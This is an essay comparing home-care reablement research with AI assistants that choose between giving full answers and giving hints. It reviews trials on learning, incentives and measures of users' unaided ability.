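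Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that designers should think less about how much an assistant helps and more about which parts of the activity it leaves to the person. For example, if "sales" could mean sales before or after refunds, the assistant might point out the ambiguity, but the user should decide which is meant, even if the assistant then writes the whole formula. The paper is theoretical, but it adds a point that the ladder leaves out, which is that even a small hint can take the one important decision away from the user.

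Suppose Priya runs a shop and has listed the sales of eight products in cells B2 to B9, with the total in B10. She wants each product's share of the total. She types =B2/B10 beside the first product and gets the right answer, but when she copies the formula down, all the other rows show an error. She pastes the formula into the assistant and asks why it works only in the first row.

The mildest help is a cue: "Click on the cell below. Which cell is it dividing by now?" Priya finds that it is dividing by B11, which is empty. She replies that the formula must have shifted down a row, but she doesn't know how to stop that. Her answer shows that she understands the calculation and the error and lacks only the notation to fix it. She can't work out notation by reasoning, so more questions would only annoy her.

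The assistant therefore moves up to a demonstration. It tells Priya that in =A2*$E$1 the dollar signs keep E1 fixed when the formula is copied, and asks where her own formula needs them. She types =B2/$B$10 and the column fills correctly. If she had fixed both cells, every row would have shown the first product's share, and the assistant could have asked her about that.

At the highest level of help, the assistant does the step: "Use =B2/$B$10 and copy it down. The dollar signs keep the total fixed." It should start here if Priya says she has a meeting in five minutes, or says she makes this table once a year and doesn't care how it works. It should also give her the formula whenever she asks for it. The explanation takes a few seconds to read, and she can ignore it.

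If she has a similar problem next month, the assistant can fade its help by asking only which cell needs to stay fixed.

The reasons for doing a task for a home care client have rough equivalents for AI assistants too. Someone whose script is deleting the wrong files needs the command that stops it. A tired person with a deadline may need the finished table. If a user's disability means practice won't help with a step, the assistant should do that step for as long as the user wants.

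### Hints and answers in a school

The best-known test of giving hints instead of answers is in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned secondary-school students to practise mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints and held back solutions, or with no AI. All of them then took an exam without AI. Richardson and colleagues report that students with the plain chatbot solved more practice problems but scored 17 percent lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. Students with the version that gave hints largely avoided this loss.

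The researchers decided who got which kind of help, so this is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of people who took answers with people who took hints. The students with the plain chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, so asking their opinion of it would not have revealed the problem.

But the hints only prevented harm. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) point out in *Turning Errors into Successes* that students who had the hints learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. A school that already has textbooks would need a reason other than better learning to buy the tutor.

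### When users stop answering

Hints also work only if people use them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned some grades to do remedial mathematics on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and does not give answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons.

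Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as researchers would expect from the same website without AI. Nearly all the students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. According to Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, many students wrote about something else or tried to talk the tutor into giving the answer.

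The trial had no version of the tutor that gave answers, so it can't show whether the tutor's refusal to give them was to blame. For most of the trial, students also had to open the tutor themselves, and struggling students often avoid asking anyone for help.

*Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, a small experiment by Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes, links disengagement more directly to hints. Its 50 participants learned about nuclear safety, a subject chosen because they would know nothing about it. Some used an unrestricted chatbot, some used a chatbot that gave only hints, and some used a system without chat that adjusted the difficulty according to their brain signals. People with the hint-only chatbot tried at first to reason from its hints, then gradually disengaged. Those with the unrestricted chatbot mostly asked for answers, and they gained the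 most on a test straight afterwards.

Clin Deffarges and colleagues attribute the unrestricted chatbot's success to the immediate test, not to deeper learning. The subject probably mattered too, because the questions were mostly about facts. Nobody can deduce a safety rule they have never heard, just as Priya could not have deduced the dollar sign.

Other users keep talking to an assistant that asks them questions, but they leave the decisions to it. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) covers 221 sessions, in which asking what to do next was the second most common kind of request. These students were doing the algebra while the tutor decided which steps to take, even though it was not supposed to direct them.

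People also differ in what they want. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) describes instructors who tried one chatbot that asked questions and another that explained things at length. They wrote more messages to the one that asked questions and more often said it had taught them something, but those who wanted an immediate answer preferred the explanations. Many liked one chatbot better but thought they had learned more from the other.

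Asher and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a tutor can ask questions without driving people away. They recruited 400 American adults who could not set up a certain kind of equation and gave them three practice problems about fences. After each attempt, some people saw only the correct answer, some also read a general explanation, and some read that explanation plus an account of their own mistake. The rest went straight into a chat with an AI tutor that asked questions. If they had not found the equation after six replies, the tutor gave and explained it.

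One problem gave a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gap for a gate. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered correctly. It then asked how the gate changed this, and the participant removed a whole side again. The participant arrived at 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 only after the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side. The tutor had done a small task analysis, which showed that the participant could write a perimeter but had misunderstood the gate.

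The tutor's questions led people to the right equation after 64 percent of their errors. On a test of harder versions of the same problems, the people who had been asked questions scored 54 percent, nine points above the average of the two groups that had read explanations. The difference was only just statistically significant, and it did not extend to test questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also found the session less frustrating than the people who read explanations did, although Asher and colleagues had expected the questions to feel like a burden.

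The session also took 13 minutes instead of about seven, so the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. And the participants were paid adults in a single session, who may tolerate more questions than a 12-year-old in a daily remedial class. Still, unlike Khanmigo, this tutor stepped in after every mistake without waiting for a request and eventually gave the answer, and designers can copy both features. Khan Academy has since redesigned its own tutor to start automatically during practice.

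A school experiment also suggests that help should be part of the exercise. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that making students practise until they got three answers in a row right did not by itself improve their results on a later test. Adding AI help produced gains, but they were only marginally significant.

### Showing people what they hand over

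An assistant could also leave full answers available and help people notice how often they ask for them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in Britain, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. One group practised without AI. The other four practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if they asked for it.

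Two of these four groups received metacognitive feedback, which helps people think about their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding next time. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Two groups, including one that got the feedback, earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for. The points were not worth money, and this scoring had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores.

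| Group | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (1.51). Both results are fragile because they would fall just short of significance with the more common two-sided test. Maier and colleagues had registered in advance that they would test only for effects in the direction they expected.

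The feedback did not clearly make people better at fractions than having no AI. The two groups that received it averaged about 65 percent on the test, the same as the group that never had the assistant. The feedback also had little harm to undo, because people who had the assistant without feedback did not score significantly worse than those without AI.

That may be because this assistant explained first and made people ask for the answer. Only 39 percent of the people who used it without feedback or points requested a complete answer, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask was enough to deter some people. They had also told participants that a test without AI would follow, which gave participants a reason to practise.

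The feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of taking one full answer after another. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after taking one, people took the next one too 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent of the time without it. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own test scores. A home care worker gives similar feedback by telling a client at the end of a visit which parts of the wash the client did herself.

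### Where to set the default

Most people don't tell an assistant how much help they want, so the designer has to decide how much it gives at first. For an adult with an ordinary task, such as an email or a tax return, it should usually give the complete answer, perhaps with a brief explanation. Maier and colleagues, who want assistants to protect learning, agree that this serves the user's goal.

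When someone is trying to learn, the assistant can start with less help, but it should increase that help quickly enough to keep the person from leaving. A home care client can't easily change carers halfway through a wash, but a student who is tired of questions can open another chatbot and get the whole solution in seconds. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which students got around restrictions this way, and other work in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them rely on the system more.

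Questions are useful when the user can work out the answer, but they are a poor way to convey a fact or a piece of notation. The questioning should also have a limit. Asher and colleagues set a limit of six replies but did not compare it with other limits, and six would feel like a lot to someone fixing a spreadsheet at work.

If an assistant gives the answer to anyone who asks, though, those who most need the practice may be the first to skip it. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people with less confidence in their own ability asked for more complete answers and did worse on the test. Refusing them the answer could drive them away, so a designer might instead make partial help easier to get, for example with buttons beside an exercise for checking an attempt or explaining one step. Maier and colleagues recommend such buttons but have not tested them.

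## Why carers and assistants give too much help or too little

Care workers who know how to step back can still end up washing the client themselves. Stay Active at Home, a Dutch programme, tried to change this by training ordinary home care staff to do tasks with clients instead of for them. Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2018) set out the reasoning in *Effects, costs and feasibility of the ‘Stay Active at Home’*. It is hard to persuade frail older people to take up exercise, but staff already visit them and could get them moving by leaving them more of the washing, dressing and cleaning.

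Reablement training for homecare staff did not clearly help their clients. *Effectiveness of a reablement training program for homecare staff* (Rooijackers, Kempen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in ten nursing teams with 313 staff. The researchers randomly assigned half the teams to the training and followed 264 clients, aged 82 on average, for 12 months, using wrist sensors to record how much they moved. Clients' inactive time rose by about 10 minutes a day with trained staff and fell by 9 minutes in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Daily tasks, mood and falls did not clearly differ between the groups either.

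### A conflict over physical performance

In the text of their review of home rehabilitation, Högstedt and colleagues wrongly credit this trial with a significant positive effect on physical performance. The trial's abstract mentions no such gain, and the full paper shows a significant difference in the opposite direction. On the 12-point Short Physical Performance Battery, scores fell from 4.3 to 3.9 among the trained teams' clients and rose from 4.2 to 4.4 in the comparison group. After adjustment, the trained group's change was 0.6 points worse (confidence interval 0.1 to 1.1).

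The mistake has probably also affected the review's combined figure, a gain of 0.12 standard deviations across three trials with 555 people, 264 of them from the Dutch trial. The Dutch result amounts to a loss of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the other two trials would need a combined gain of about 0.4 to bring the average to 0.12. But neither found a significant difference in its physical tests, and Högstedt and colleagues saw no serious inconsistency among the three. The numbers fit much better if the reviewers entered the Dutch loss as a gain. With the sign corrected, the combined effect would be close to zero, perhaps slightly negative. The review's conclusion that reablement had no significant effect on physical performance would still hold.

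These results don't establish that the training made people weaker. Rooijackers and colleagues tested about a dozen outcomes, and at least one of that many will often look significant by chance. With only ten teams, they also couldn't fully allow for differences between teams, so the published interval probably understates the uncertainty.

### Why the training made no difference

The programme could have failed because staff went on doing tasks for clients, or because staff changed how they worked but clients did not benefit.

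In *Effectiveness Of A Staff Training Program To Stimulate Physical Activity In Homecare*, Metzelthin, Rooijackers and colleagues (2021) found that trained staff were no more confident than untrained staff about getting clients to be active, and expected no better results from doing so. Staff who followed more of the programme were more confident, but they may have been keener from the start.

Staff were more positive in interviews. Many said they now looked more carefully at what clients could do, according to *Process evaluation of a reablement training program for homecare staff* (Rooijackers, Zijlstra and colleagues, 2021). But the researchers invited only staff who had attended at least half the meetings, and the interviewer had also been one of the trainers. Nobody filmed or recorded the visits, so we don't know how often staff still did up buttons for clients who could do it themselves.

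The small amount of training may explain the lack of effect better than low attendance does. Staff went to 73 percent of the meetings on average, and missing a quarter of a course should weaken its effect without eliminating it. The full programme for nursing staff was nine hours over nine months, of which they attended about six. Groups averaged 14 people at the team meetings, and the trainers said that they spent more time explaining skills than practising them. Staff completed 57 percent of the assignments meant for practice between meetings.

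Nursing staff also make short visits, often under time pressure. One nurse aide said that on a busy day "very quickly you're inclined to just say 'let me do that for you'". Short, rushed visits can't fully explain why carers help too much, because more than half of the people trained were domestic workers, who usually stay for a couple of hours.

Habits and expectations probably played a part. The clients had been receiving home care for more than five years on average. Some felt too old or too weak to do more, some thought they were entitled to care, and others were afraid of losing it. Staff made most progress with new clients, who had never got used to having everything done for them. The Australian trial, which greatly reduced the need for personal care, recruited people new to the service.

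Staff also acted from habit. One aide had learned from the start of her career to do basically everything for people. Many of the nursing staff already knew most of the course content from earlier training. The district nurses thought that staff found it harder to apply the knowledge than to acquire it, a problem that more information would not have solved.

The programme also lacked the therapists, new goal-setting tools and clear division of roles that other reablement services have. The district nurses suspected that some staff thought assessing what a client could do was the nurses' job. Rooijackers and colleagues suggest working with clients directly as well as through staff. They add that the provider was already known for encouraging independence, so the comparison group may have received similar care.

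The wrist sensors could easily have missed a small benefit, since ten more minutes of washing would be hard to detect among 800 inactive minutes a day. But the questionnaire on daily tasks showed no clear benefit either.

The study doesn't show which of these causes mattered most. The staff took a short course, and their clients had long been used to full help. Those two facts are enough to make a null result unsurprising. Payment by the hour is an unlikely cause, because the provider received a fixed sum per client however much care it gave. Staff said this arrangement made them less constrained by time.

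### What pushes carers to do too much

Doing a task for a client is usually faster than helping the client do it. The worker saves time right away, while any harm to the client appears gradually and may never be traced to the worker. Staff turnover makes this worse, since a new worker doesn't know which steps the client can manage. Ambugo, Dar and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff in six Norwegian municipalities for *A qualitative study on promoting reablement among older people living at home*. The staff supported reablement, but they described heavy workloads, high turnover, too little training and poor cooperation between care units.

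A survey in nursing homes suggests that the workplace matters more than the individual worker. In *Do nursing staff encourage functional activity among nursing home residents?* (2017), Kuk, den Ouden and colleagues asked 368 Dutch staff how often residents on their ward were encouraged to do things themselves, from 1 (never) to 9 (always). The average was 6.9 for self-care but only 4.1 for household tasks, and 11 percent said that residents were almost always encouraged to fold or put away clothes. Staff's experience and qualifications made no consistent difference. The largest difference was between types of ward. Staff encouraged household tasks more on wards for people with conditions such as dementia than on wards for people with physical problems. Staff were rating their own wards, so the true figures may be lower.

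Relatives can undo what staff encourage. One nurse assistant in the Dutch programme described a woman who was slowly doing more for herself until her son told her to leave it for the staff. In the nursing home survey, only half the staff said they almost always encouraged families not to help unless a resident couldn't manage.

Hourly payment can add to the pressure to give too much help. If a council pays £18.78 an hour, a provider loses about £113 a week in income when it helps a client improve enough to need four hours of care a week instead of ten. It loses less if it can send the worker to someone on a waiting list, as many providers can when staff are scarce.

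English councils have often bought care by "time and task", specifying how long a visit lasts and what the worker does in it. NICE's *Appendix D*, a collection of expert testimony for English guidance on home care, describes how tight budgets tend to limit services to short visits for essential personal care. Some clients would rather go to the library or sit in the garden than have a bath. A worker with half an hour to get a client showered can't let the client take 45 minutes over it. In the same document, the head of Home Instead, a home care company, argues that short visits make clients more dependent. The company sells visits of at least an hour, so it has an interest in the argument. But other providers, interviewed for *Home care providers as collaborators in commissioning arrangements* (Davies, 2020), called the councils' purchasing overly prescriptive and complained that it kept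 changing.

### When independence becomes a reason to cut care

Paying a fixed sum per client, as in the Dutch trial, removes the reward for extra hours but gives the provider a reason to offer too little care, since it saves money on every hour it doesn't give. Public authorities have a similar incentive because they buy reablement partly to spend less on care. Their accounts show the same saving whether a client has learned to shower alone or has simply lost the visit. Ambugo and colleagues link reablement to a wider policy of "active ageing", which can also shift responsibility onto older people and their relatives.

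The Dutch trial shows that a saving alone proves little. Domestic help cost €173 less per client in the trained group, but those clients were no more able than the others. They may have taken on some cleaning without getting measurably fitter, or staff may have cut the clients' hours of help too far. The difference may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared several kinds of cost.

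If clients lose a visit as soon as they can manage without it, those who fear losing care have a reason to hide what they can do. Withdrawing help too quickly may therefore make it harder for a service to stop giving too much help.

Supporters of reablement can reply that someone who showers safely alone doesn't need a daily visit, and that the time can go to someone who does. The Australian trial gives this some support, since people in the programme needed much less personal care without functioning any worse than those in usual care. But staff had first taught them easier ways to do things, so a council that cut the visits and skipped the teaching could not expect the same result.

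The effect on families is much less clear. If a client's paid care falls from ten hours a week to four while her daughter's help rises from two hours to eight, the council has saved money but the client is no more independent. The trials' figures on function and care use would not show this shift, because they don't include relatives' hours. Reablement could also lighten a family's work, such as when a man no longer has to dress his wife.

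IMPACT's *Reablement evidence review* (2025) identifies two things services could improve: how they involve relatives, and how they follow up with people who need more help to keep up their skills. This suggests that services are weak at involving families, but it doesn't show how much extra work families do. The Dutch researchers planned to count costs to society, which often include unpaid care, and found no difference in any category except domestic help. That is only mildly reassuring, because the programme changed so little that it had little work to pass on to families.

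### Paying for results in Wiltshire

Wiltshire, a county in south-west England, tried to avoid both problems by paying providers for what clients achieved. Its scheme, Help to Live at Home, began in 2011. James Cawley, who helped run the council's adult care purchasing, described it in testimony to NICE. Four providers were each responsible for all the home care in one part of the county. The provider and client wrote a plan that set out the client's goals (such as cooking a meal or not falling in the bath), how long they would take and what they would cost.

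The provider received full payment only if the client and the council agreed that the client had achieved the outcomes. If the client had not achieved them, the council decided whether the provider was to blame and could impose a penalty, which the provider could appeal. Providers earned a reward when clients recovered faster than planned.

Under these rules, a provider has less reason to keep clients dependent, and it can't just declare them independent, because clients have a say in the review. It also can't pick the easiest clients, because it must serve everyone in its area. But a provider that helps write the plan could propose a generous timetable and then collect the reward for beating it.

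By April 2014, 48 percent of people who had used the reablement service needed no further care, and another 23.7 percent needed less. The number of people going into residential care had fallen from 1,126 to 872 in three years. Cawley also gives 872 as the new figure for nursing homes, down from 905, so one of the 872s may be a copying error. The council had replaced 90 contracts worth £14 million with eight worth £11 million. Its hourly rate had dropped from £18.78 to £16.06, which could make it harder to improve care workers' pay, another aim of the scheme, although larger contracts may have reduced providers' other costs.

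These results have no comparison group, and they come from the council that designed the scheme. Many clients would probably have needed less care anyway, as clients given usual care did in the Australian trial. NICE's researchers found only one small study of home care organised around outcomes, too little to show whether or why it works. After visiting Wiltshire, Bolton sees a "compelling logic" in the approach in *How outcomes-based commissioning could meet the challenges facing domiciliary care*, but that doesn't show that the incentive worked.

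Local reporting was less favourable. Marlborough News Online's *Mears Care is new provider for Marlborough area* reports critics' view that such contracts can be a cover for shorter visits, though they can also serve people's needs better. It describes recruiting and keeping staff as a key problem for care providers across the county. The same site's *Will the Better Care Fund produce better care* relays accounts of local visits in which the worker did little more than look round the door and ask if the client was all right. These are anecdotes, and very short visits were a national problem at the time. Still, an agency without enough workers will struggle to give patient help, however the council pays it.

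### Similar pressures on AI assistants

Companies that make AI assistants also have reasons to give too much help or too little. If a company judges its assistant by users' ratings, or by how many of them come back, complete answers will usually do better than hints, since users who dislike hints can easily switch to a competitor. A company that charges for each use, like a home care agency paid by the hour, earns less from customers who learn to manage alone.

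A flat monthly subscription is more like the Dutch provider's fixed sum. Each answer adds to the company's computing bill but brings in no extra money, so the most profitable customer is one who asks for little and never cancels. The company could save money by shortening its answers and say that it was encouraging people to think for themselves.

Good teaching can cost more than giving the answer, though. Asher and colleagues' tutor needed up to six replies to help someone find an equation that it could have given in one. A company that wanted to cut costs would be more likely to offer brief, unhelpful replies than patient questions. One way to tell whether an assistant is holding back to teach or to save money is to check whether users can still get the full answer when they ask for it.

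A crude target for independence could do similar damage. If managers rewarded a team for reducing repeat questions, the team could meet the target by explaining things better or by making the assistant so tiresome that people stopped using it.

These are predictions from incentives. The evidence from home care can't show whether any AI company behaves this way.

### Is an instruction to a model like staff training?

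By analogy with Stay Active at Home, a developer's instruction to a model to protect users' abilities might achieve little if everything else stays the same, including the ratings used in training and users' wish to finish quickly. The Dutch trial didn't involve AI, however, and it was an imperfect test of training under bad incentives. Staff were still short of time and clients still expected full help, but the provider had no financial reason to do more than clients needed.

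Unlike members of a care team, who missed a third of their meetings if they were nursing staff, every copy of a model can receive the same instruction. A model also doesn't have another client waiting or years of experience doing things the old way. An instruction may therefore change a model's behavior more reliably than a slide presentation changes a nurse's routine. Users may still not benefit, just as most students seldom wrote to Khanmigo, the school tutor, when they made a mistake.

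Care staff, however, can see the results of holding back. One domestic worker in the Dutch programme described being met at the door by a client who was proud of having cleaned out a cupboard alone, and said that moments like this made the work worthwhile. Training a model on ratings of single answers does not reward it for a user's later success. If raters keep preferring complete answers, further training may weaken the effect of the instruction.

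In the Dutch study, Rooijackers and colleagues say that recordings of visits would have shown more reliably what staff did. AI companies often have written records of conversations, so where users' privacy allows, they can check whether an instruction has changed the assistant's replies before they test whether the change helps anyone.

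## Measuring what users can do without help

To find out whether an assistant preserves its users' abilities, researchers first have to define ability. *The ICF* (2024), the World Health Organization's overview of its system for describing functioning and disability, separates capacity from performance. Capacity is what a person can do in a standard setting, often a clinic, and performance is what they actually do in their usual surroundings. In *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning* (2025), Ruiz-Garrós, Laborda Soriano and colleagues give the example of an older man who might walk 500 metres for a physiotherapist but only short distances at home because he is afraid of falling.

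Interviewers rated 129 people aged 50 or over in Aragón, Spain, on what they could do and what they actually did. In domestic life, such as shopping and cooking, 40.5 percent did less than they could, and 29 percent did less than they could in self-care. In community life, 13 percent did more than their rated capacity, presumably because other people or their surroundings helped. The interviewers relied partly on what participants and their companions told them, so the ratings are partly a matter of judgement. *Gaps between Activities of Daily Living Performance and Capacity* reports that people with mild dementia did instrumental tasks less independently than they could, but had no such gap in basic self-care.

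Staff need to know both whether someone can do a task and whether they actually do it. Someone who can cook but never does may need a safer stove or a husband who lets her do the cooking, while someone who can't cook needs practice or someone to cook for them.

AI users usually have the opposite gap, since they produce better work with the assistant than they could alone. WHO's system allows for this by letting assessors rate capacity and performance with and without assistance. For a spreadsheet user, the four combinations answer different questions:

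| | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (a test under set conditions) | How good a sales table can she produce in 20 minutes? | Can she write the formulas herself? |
| Performance (her ordinary work) | What does she hand in on a normal Tuesday? | What does she hand in when the assistant is down? |

Most experiments with AI measure how well people do on a test without help, which the WHO calls capacity without assistance. People might do better at work, where they have colleagues and old files to copy from, or worse, because they have less incentive to concentrate.

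Performance without assistance is hard to measure in home care. *Description of the person-environment interaction*, which reports an Italian study of disability, defines it as the "probable level" of functioning without other people's support. Assessors have to estimate this level because they can't reasonably withdraw a person's care to observe it. Researchers studying an AI assistant can measure unaided performance directly by switching the assistant off for an afternoon, if users agree.

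Specialists also struggle with the terms "capacity" and "performance". Kaarsbo, Phillip and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician-reported assessments of capacity and performance qualifiers in the ICF*, screened more than 5,000 records for studies in which clinicians rated capacity or performance as WHO defines them. They found five, all about walking or using the arms and hands. They warn that a "performance-based" test may not measure performance in WHO's sense. Anyone who reports that an assistant improved people's "performance" should say whether the assistant was switched on when performance was measured.

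### What reablement's instruments leave out

Buma and colleagues counted twelve different measures of daily activities in 20 studies of reablement. The table compares the main kinds of instrument.

| Instrument | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| COPM | Clients' own ratings of up to five activities they chose | Other activities, and how well an observer would say they did |
| Barthel Index | Ratings of basic self-care and mobility, from 0 to 100 | Cooking, shopping and leisure, and gains by people who start near the top |
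| Short Physical Performance Battery | Balance, a four-metre walk and five rises from a chair | Whether people use their strength, and easier ways they have found to do things |
| Quality-of-life scales | How people rate their health or their lives | Whether ability, company or something else caused a change |
| Hours of care | How much paid help people receive | Ability, and usually unpaid help |

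The COPM matches the purpose of reablement most closely because clients decide what matters. *Systematic review of measurement properties of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure* (De Waal, Haaksma and colleagues, 2022) found that older people in rehabilitation gave similar scores when they repeated the interview, though agreement between interviewers was only moderate.

People's standards can also change, which researchers call response shift. A woman who rates her cooking 6 when she can make soup may rate it 6 again when she can make a full dinner, because she now expects more of herself. Ohno, Tomori and colleagues (2021), in *Examining minimal important change of the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure*, used patients' own sense of having improved to judge how large a change in the score matters. A shift in standards could distort both the score and that judgement.

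A more basic problem with the Barthel Index is that clients can score near the maximum before reablement begins. For the eight-week Short-Term Restorative Care programme, the only outcome the Australian government required providers to report was the total score on a modified version of the index, before and after. Schmidt, Broszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Modified Barthel Index for Policy and Practice in Reablement*, examined the scores of 921 clients of one provider. On entry, the median client already had 92 points out of 100, and the median score was full marks for most individual activities.

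By the end, 565 clients had gained at least a point and 356 had not. The median starting score was 89 among those who improved and 98 among those who did not. A client who starts at 98 can gain at most two points, even if she has learned to cook and take the bus again. A provider could look better on this index just by taking clients who start with lower scores.

Schmidt and colleagues also make a weaker argument against the index. In their analysis, exercise physiologists (specialists in exercise for people with health problems) were the only profession clearly linked to improvement, and adding other professions did not strengthen the link. They count this against the index because they expect teams to do better, but an outcome measure is supposed to help find out whether teams do better. The comparison was also limited, because only 37 of the 921 clients did not have an exercise physiologist.

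An easy test can also hide a decline. An experienced programmer could lose a lot of skill and still get full marks on a beginner's quiz, so a test for deskilling has to be hard enough that skilled people don't all get full marks.

Two instruments can show different amounts of change in the same people. In *Outcomes of reablement and their measurement*, Beresford, Mayhew and colleagues (2019) followed 186 clients of three English services. Between entry and discharge, the average Barthel score rose from 72 to 80. The average on the Nottingham scale, which covers activities such as housework, getting about and leisure, rose only from 9.7 to 10.4 out of 22, a change that was not statistically significant. Among the 52 people with Nottingham scores at both discharge and six months later, the average rose from 11.5 to 13.3 over those six months.

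People may need to be able to wash safely before they try taking the bus. If so, a study that ends at discharge will miss the later gains. But there was no comparison group, so those gains may have come from continued healing. The Nottingham scale gives no point for a task that someone can do only with help, so a client who goes from watching her daughter cook to doing most of the cooking herself would score the same as before.

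Quality-of-life scores can rise because of the help itself. Beresford and colleagues suspect that clients reported better social contact at discharge partly because reablement workers had been visiting them. An assistant's users might likewise report feeling better because they enjoy talking to it. That would matter, but it wouldn't show that they could do more without help.

### What fewer hours of care can mean

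If a home care client's visits fall from seven a week to two, she may be able to do more for herself, the service may be offering less, or she may have given up asking. Researchers can't tell which from the number of visits alone, so they need other measurements.

| Why the visits fell | What she can do without help | Her requests for care | Tasks at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can do more | More than before | Fewer | She does them |
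| The service offers less | No change | As many, with some refused | Undone, or relatives do them |
| She has stopped asking | No change | Fewer | Undone, or relatives do them |

More than one of these can happen at once. In the Australian trial by Lewin and colleagues, for instance, people in the programme needed far less personal care but did not function measurably better overall.

Paid hours can also be a small part of the help people get. Participants in Beresford and colleagues' study averaged about three hours of paid care a week and 24 hours from family and friends when they entered reablement. Six months after discharge, they averaged half an hour of paid care and 11 hours from family and friends. This is some evidence that services were not just passing the work to relatives. However, only 56 people reported their unpaid care at six months, compared with 177 at the start, and those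 who remained in the study had been more able to begin with.

A fall in messages to an AI assistant is just as ambiguous. Users may have learned to write their own formulas, they may have found the hints annoying and moved to a competitor, or the company may have tightened its limits. To tell these apart, the company would have to test what users can do without help and ask where else they get help.

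### How to test an assistant's users

A study of whether an assistant preserves ability could follow these steps:

1. Ask users which tasks they want to be able to do themselves. In the COPM interviews, Langeland and colleagues had people rate the importance of each activity from 1 to 10 before they chose up to five. Add one task that everybody does, so that the groups have a score in common.
2. Test users on these tasks without the assistant before the study begins. Try the test out beforehand to make sure that most people score somewhere in the middle.
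3. Randomly assign the form of help. One group might get full answers, another hints with the answer on request, and a third no assistant.
4. Test everyone without help again, once straight afterwards and once after a delay. Choose the delay according to when people would need the skill, such as at an exam in June.
5. Record wellbeing, effort and who drops out.

The third step is difficult outside a laboratory, because people assigned to work without an assistant can easily open one, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. If researchers can't prevent this, they can still compare two forms of help. They would learn which is better for users' abilities, but not whether either is better than no AI.

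Researchers should also name one main outcome in advance. *ASSIST* (Assander, Bergström and colleagues, 2022), a small Swedish pilot of a reablement programme, compared seven people in the programme with ten in ordinary home care on 15 scores. Only one score, people's rating of their own health, improved significantly more with the programme. Even if the programme did nothing, there would be about an even chance of at least one such result, assuming the scores were independent.

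In the reablement group, the average Barthel score rose by 28 points over ten weeks, while the average on an index of how often people did household and social activities fell by about half. The activity index probably fell because it covers the previous three or six months, which at the second interview would have included the illness and the hospital stay. Asking AI users two months into a study how often they wrote code unaided "in the past six months" would have the same fault.

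### A worked case with logic puzzles

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested help with logic puzzles on adults in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree. Each puzzle had six objects to put in order and five rules that allowed only one order. Participants had two attempts, then saw the solution.

In the first phase, which lasted about eight minutes, everyone worked without AI. In the second, which lasted 20 minutes, two of the three groups could click for help, and each click revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click subtracted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The third phase repeated the first with new puzzles, again without AI. The main measure was the number of objects a person placed correctly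 per minute.

| Help in the second phase | People | Average requests for help | Gain from first phase to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | – | 1.95 objects a minute |
| 0.18 points a click | 39 | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 points a click | 43 | 6.7 | 1.32 |

This table shows why a before-and-after comparison misleads. Someone who saw only the bottom row would find that people were much better at puzzles after 20 minutes with cheap AI help than before, and might conclude that the AI had taught them. But people get better at puzzles by doing puzzles. The 75 participants who never asked for help, including some who could have, went from 2.03 correct objects a minute to 3.86, a rise of 90 percent. The learning gain with cheap help was 1.32, but to estimate the effect of the help, researchers have to subtract the gain without it:

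effect of help = gain with help − gain without help = 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63

Comparing scores only before and after a programme also makes reablement look more effective than it is. In the small Swedish study, average COPM performance scores rose by 3.4 points with reablement, well over the 2 points that many researchers treat as meaningful. But they also rose by more than 2.5 points with ordinary home care, both in that study and in the smaller Norwegian trial. Before-and-after comparisons can also make help look harmful, because participants who are tired or bored by the last test will score lower even if the assistant did them no harm.

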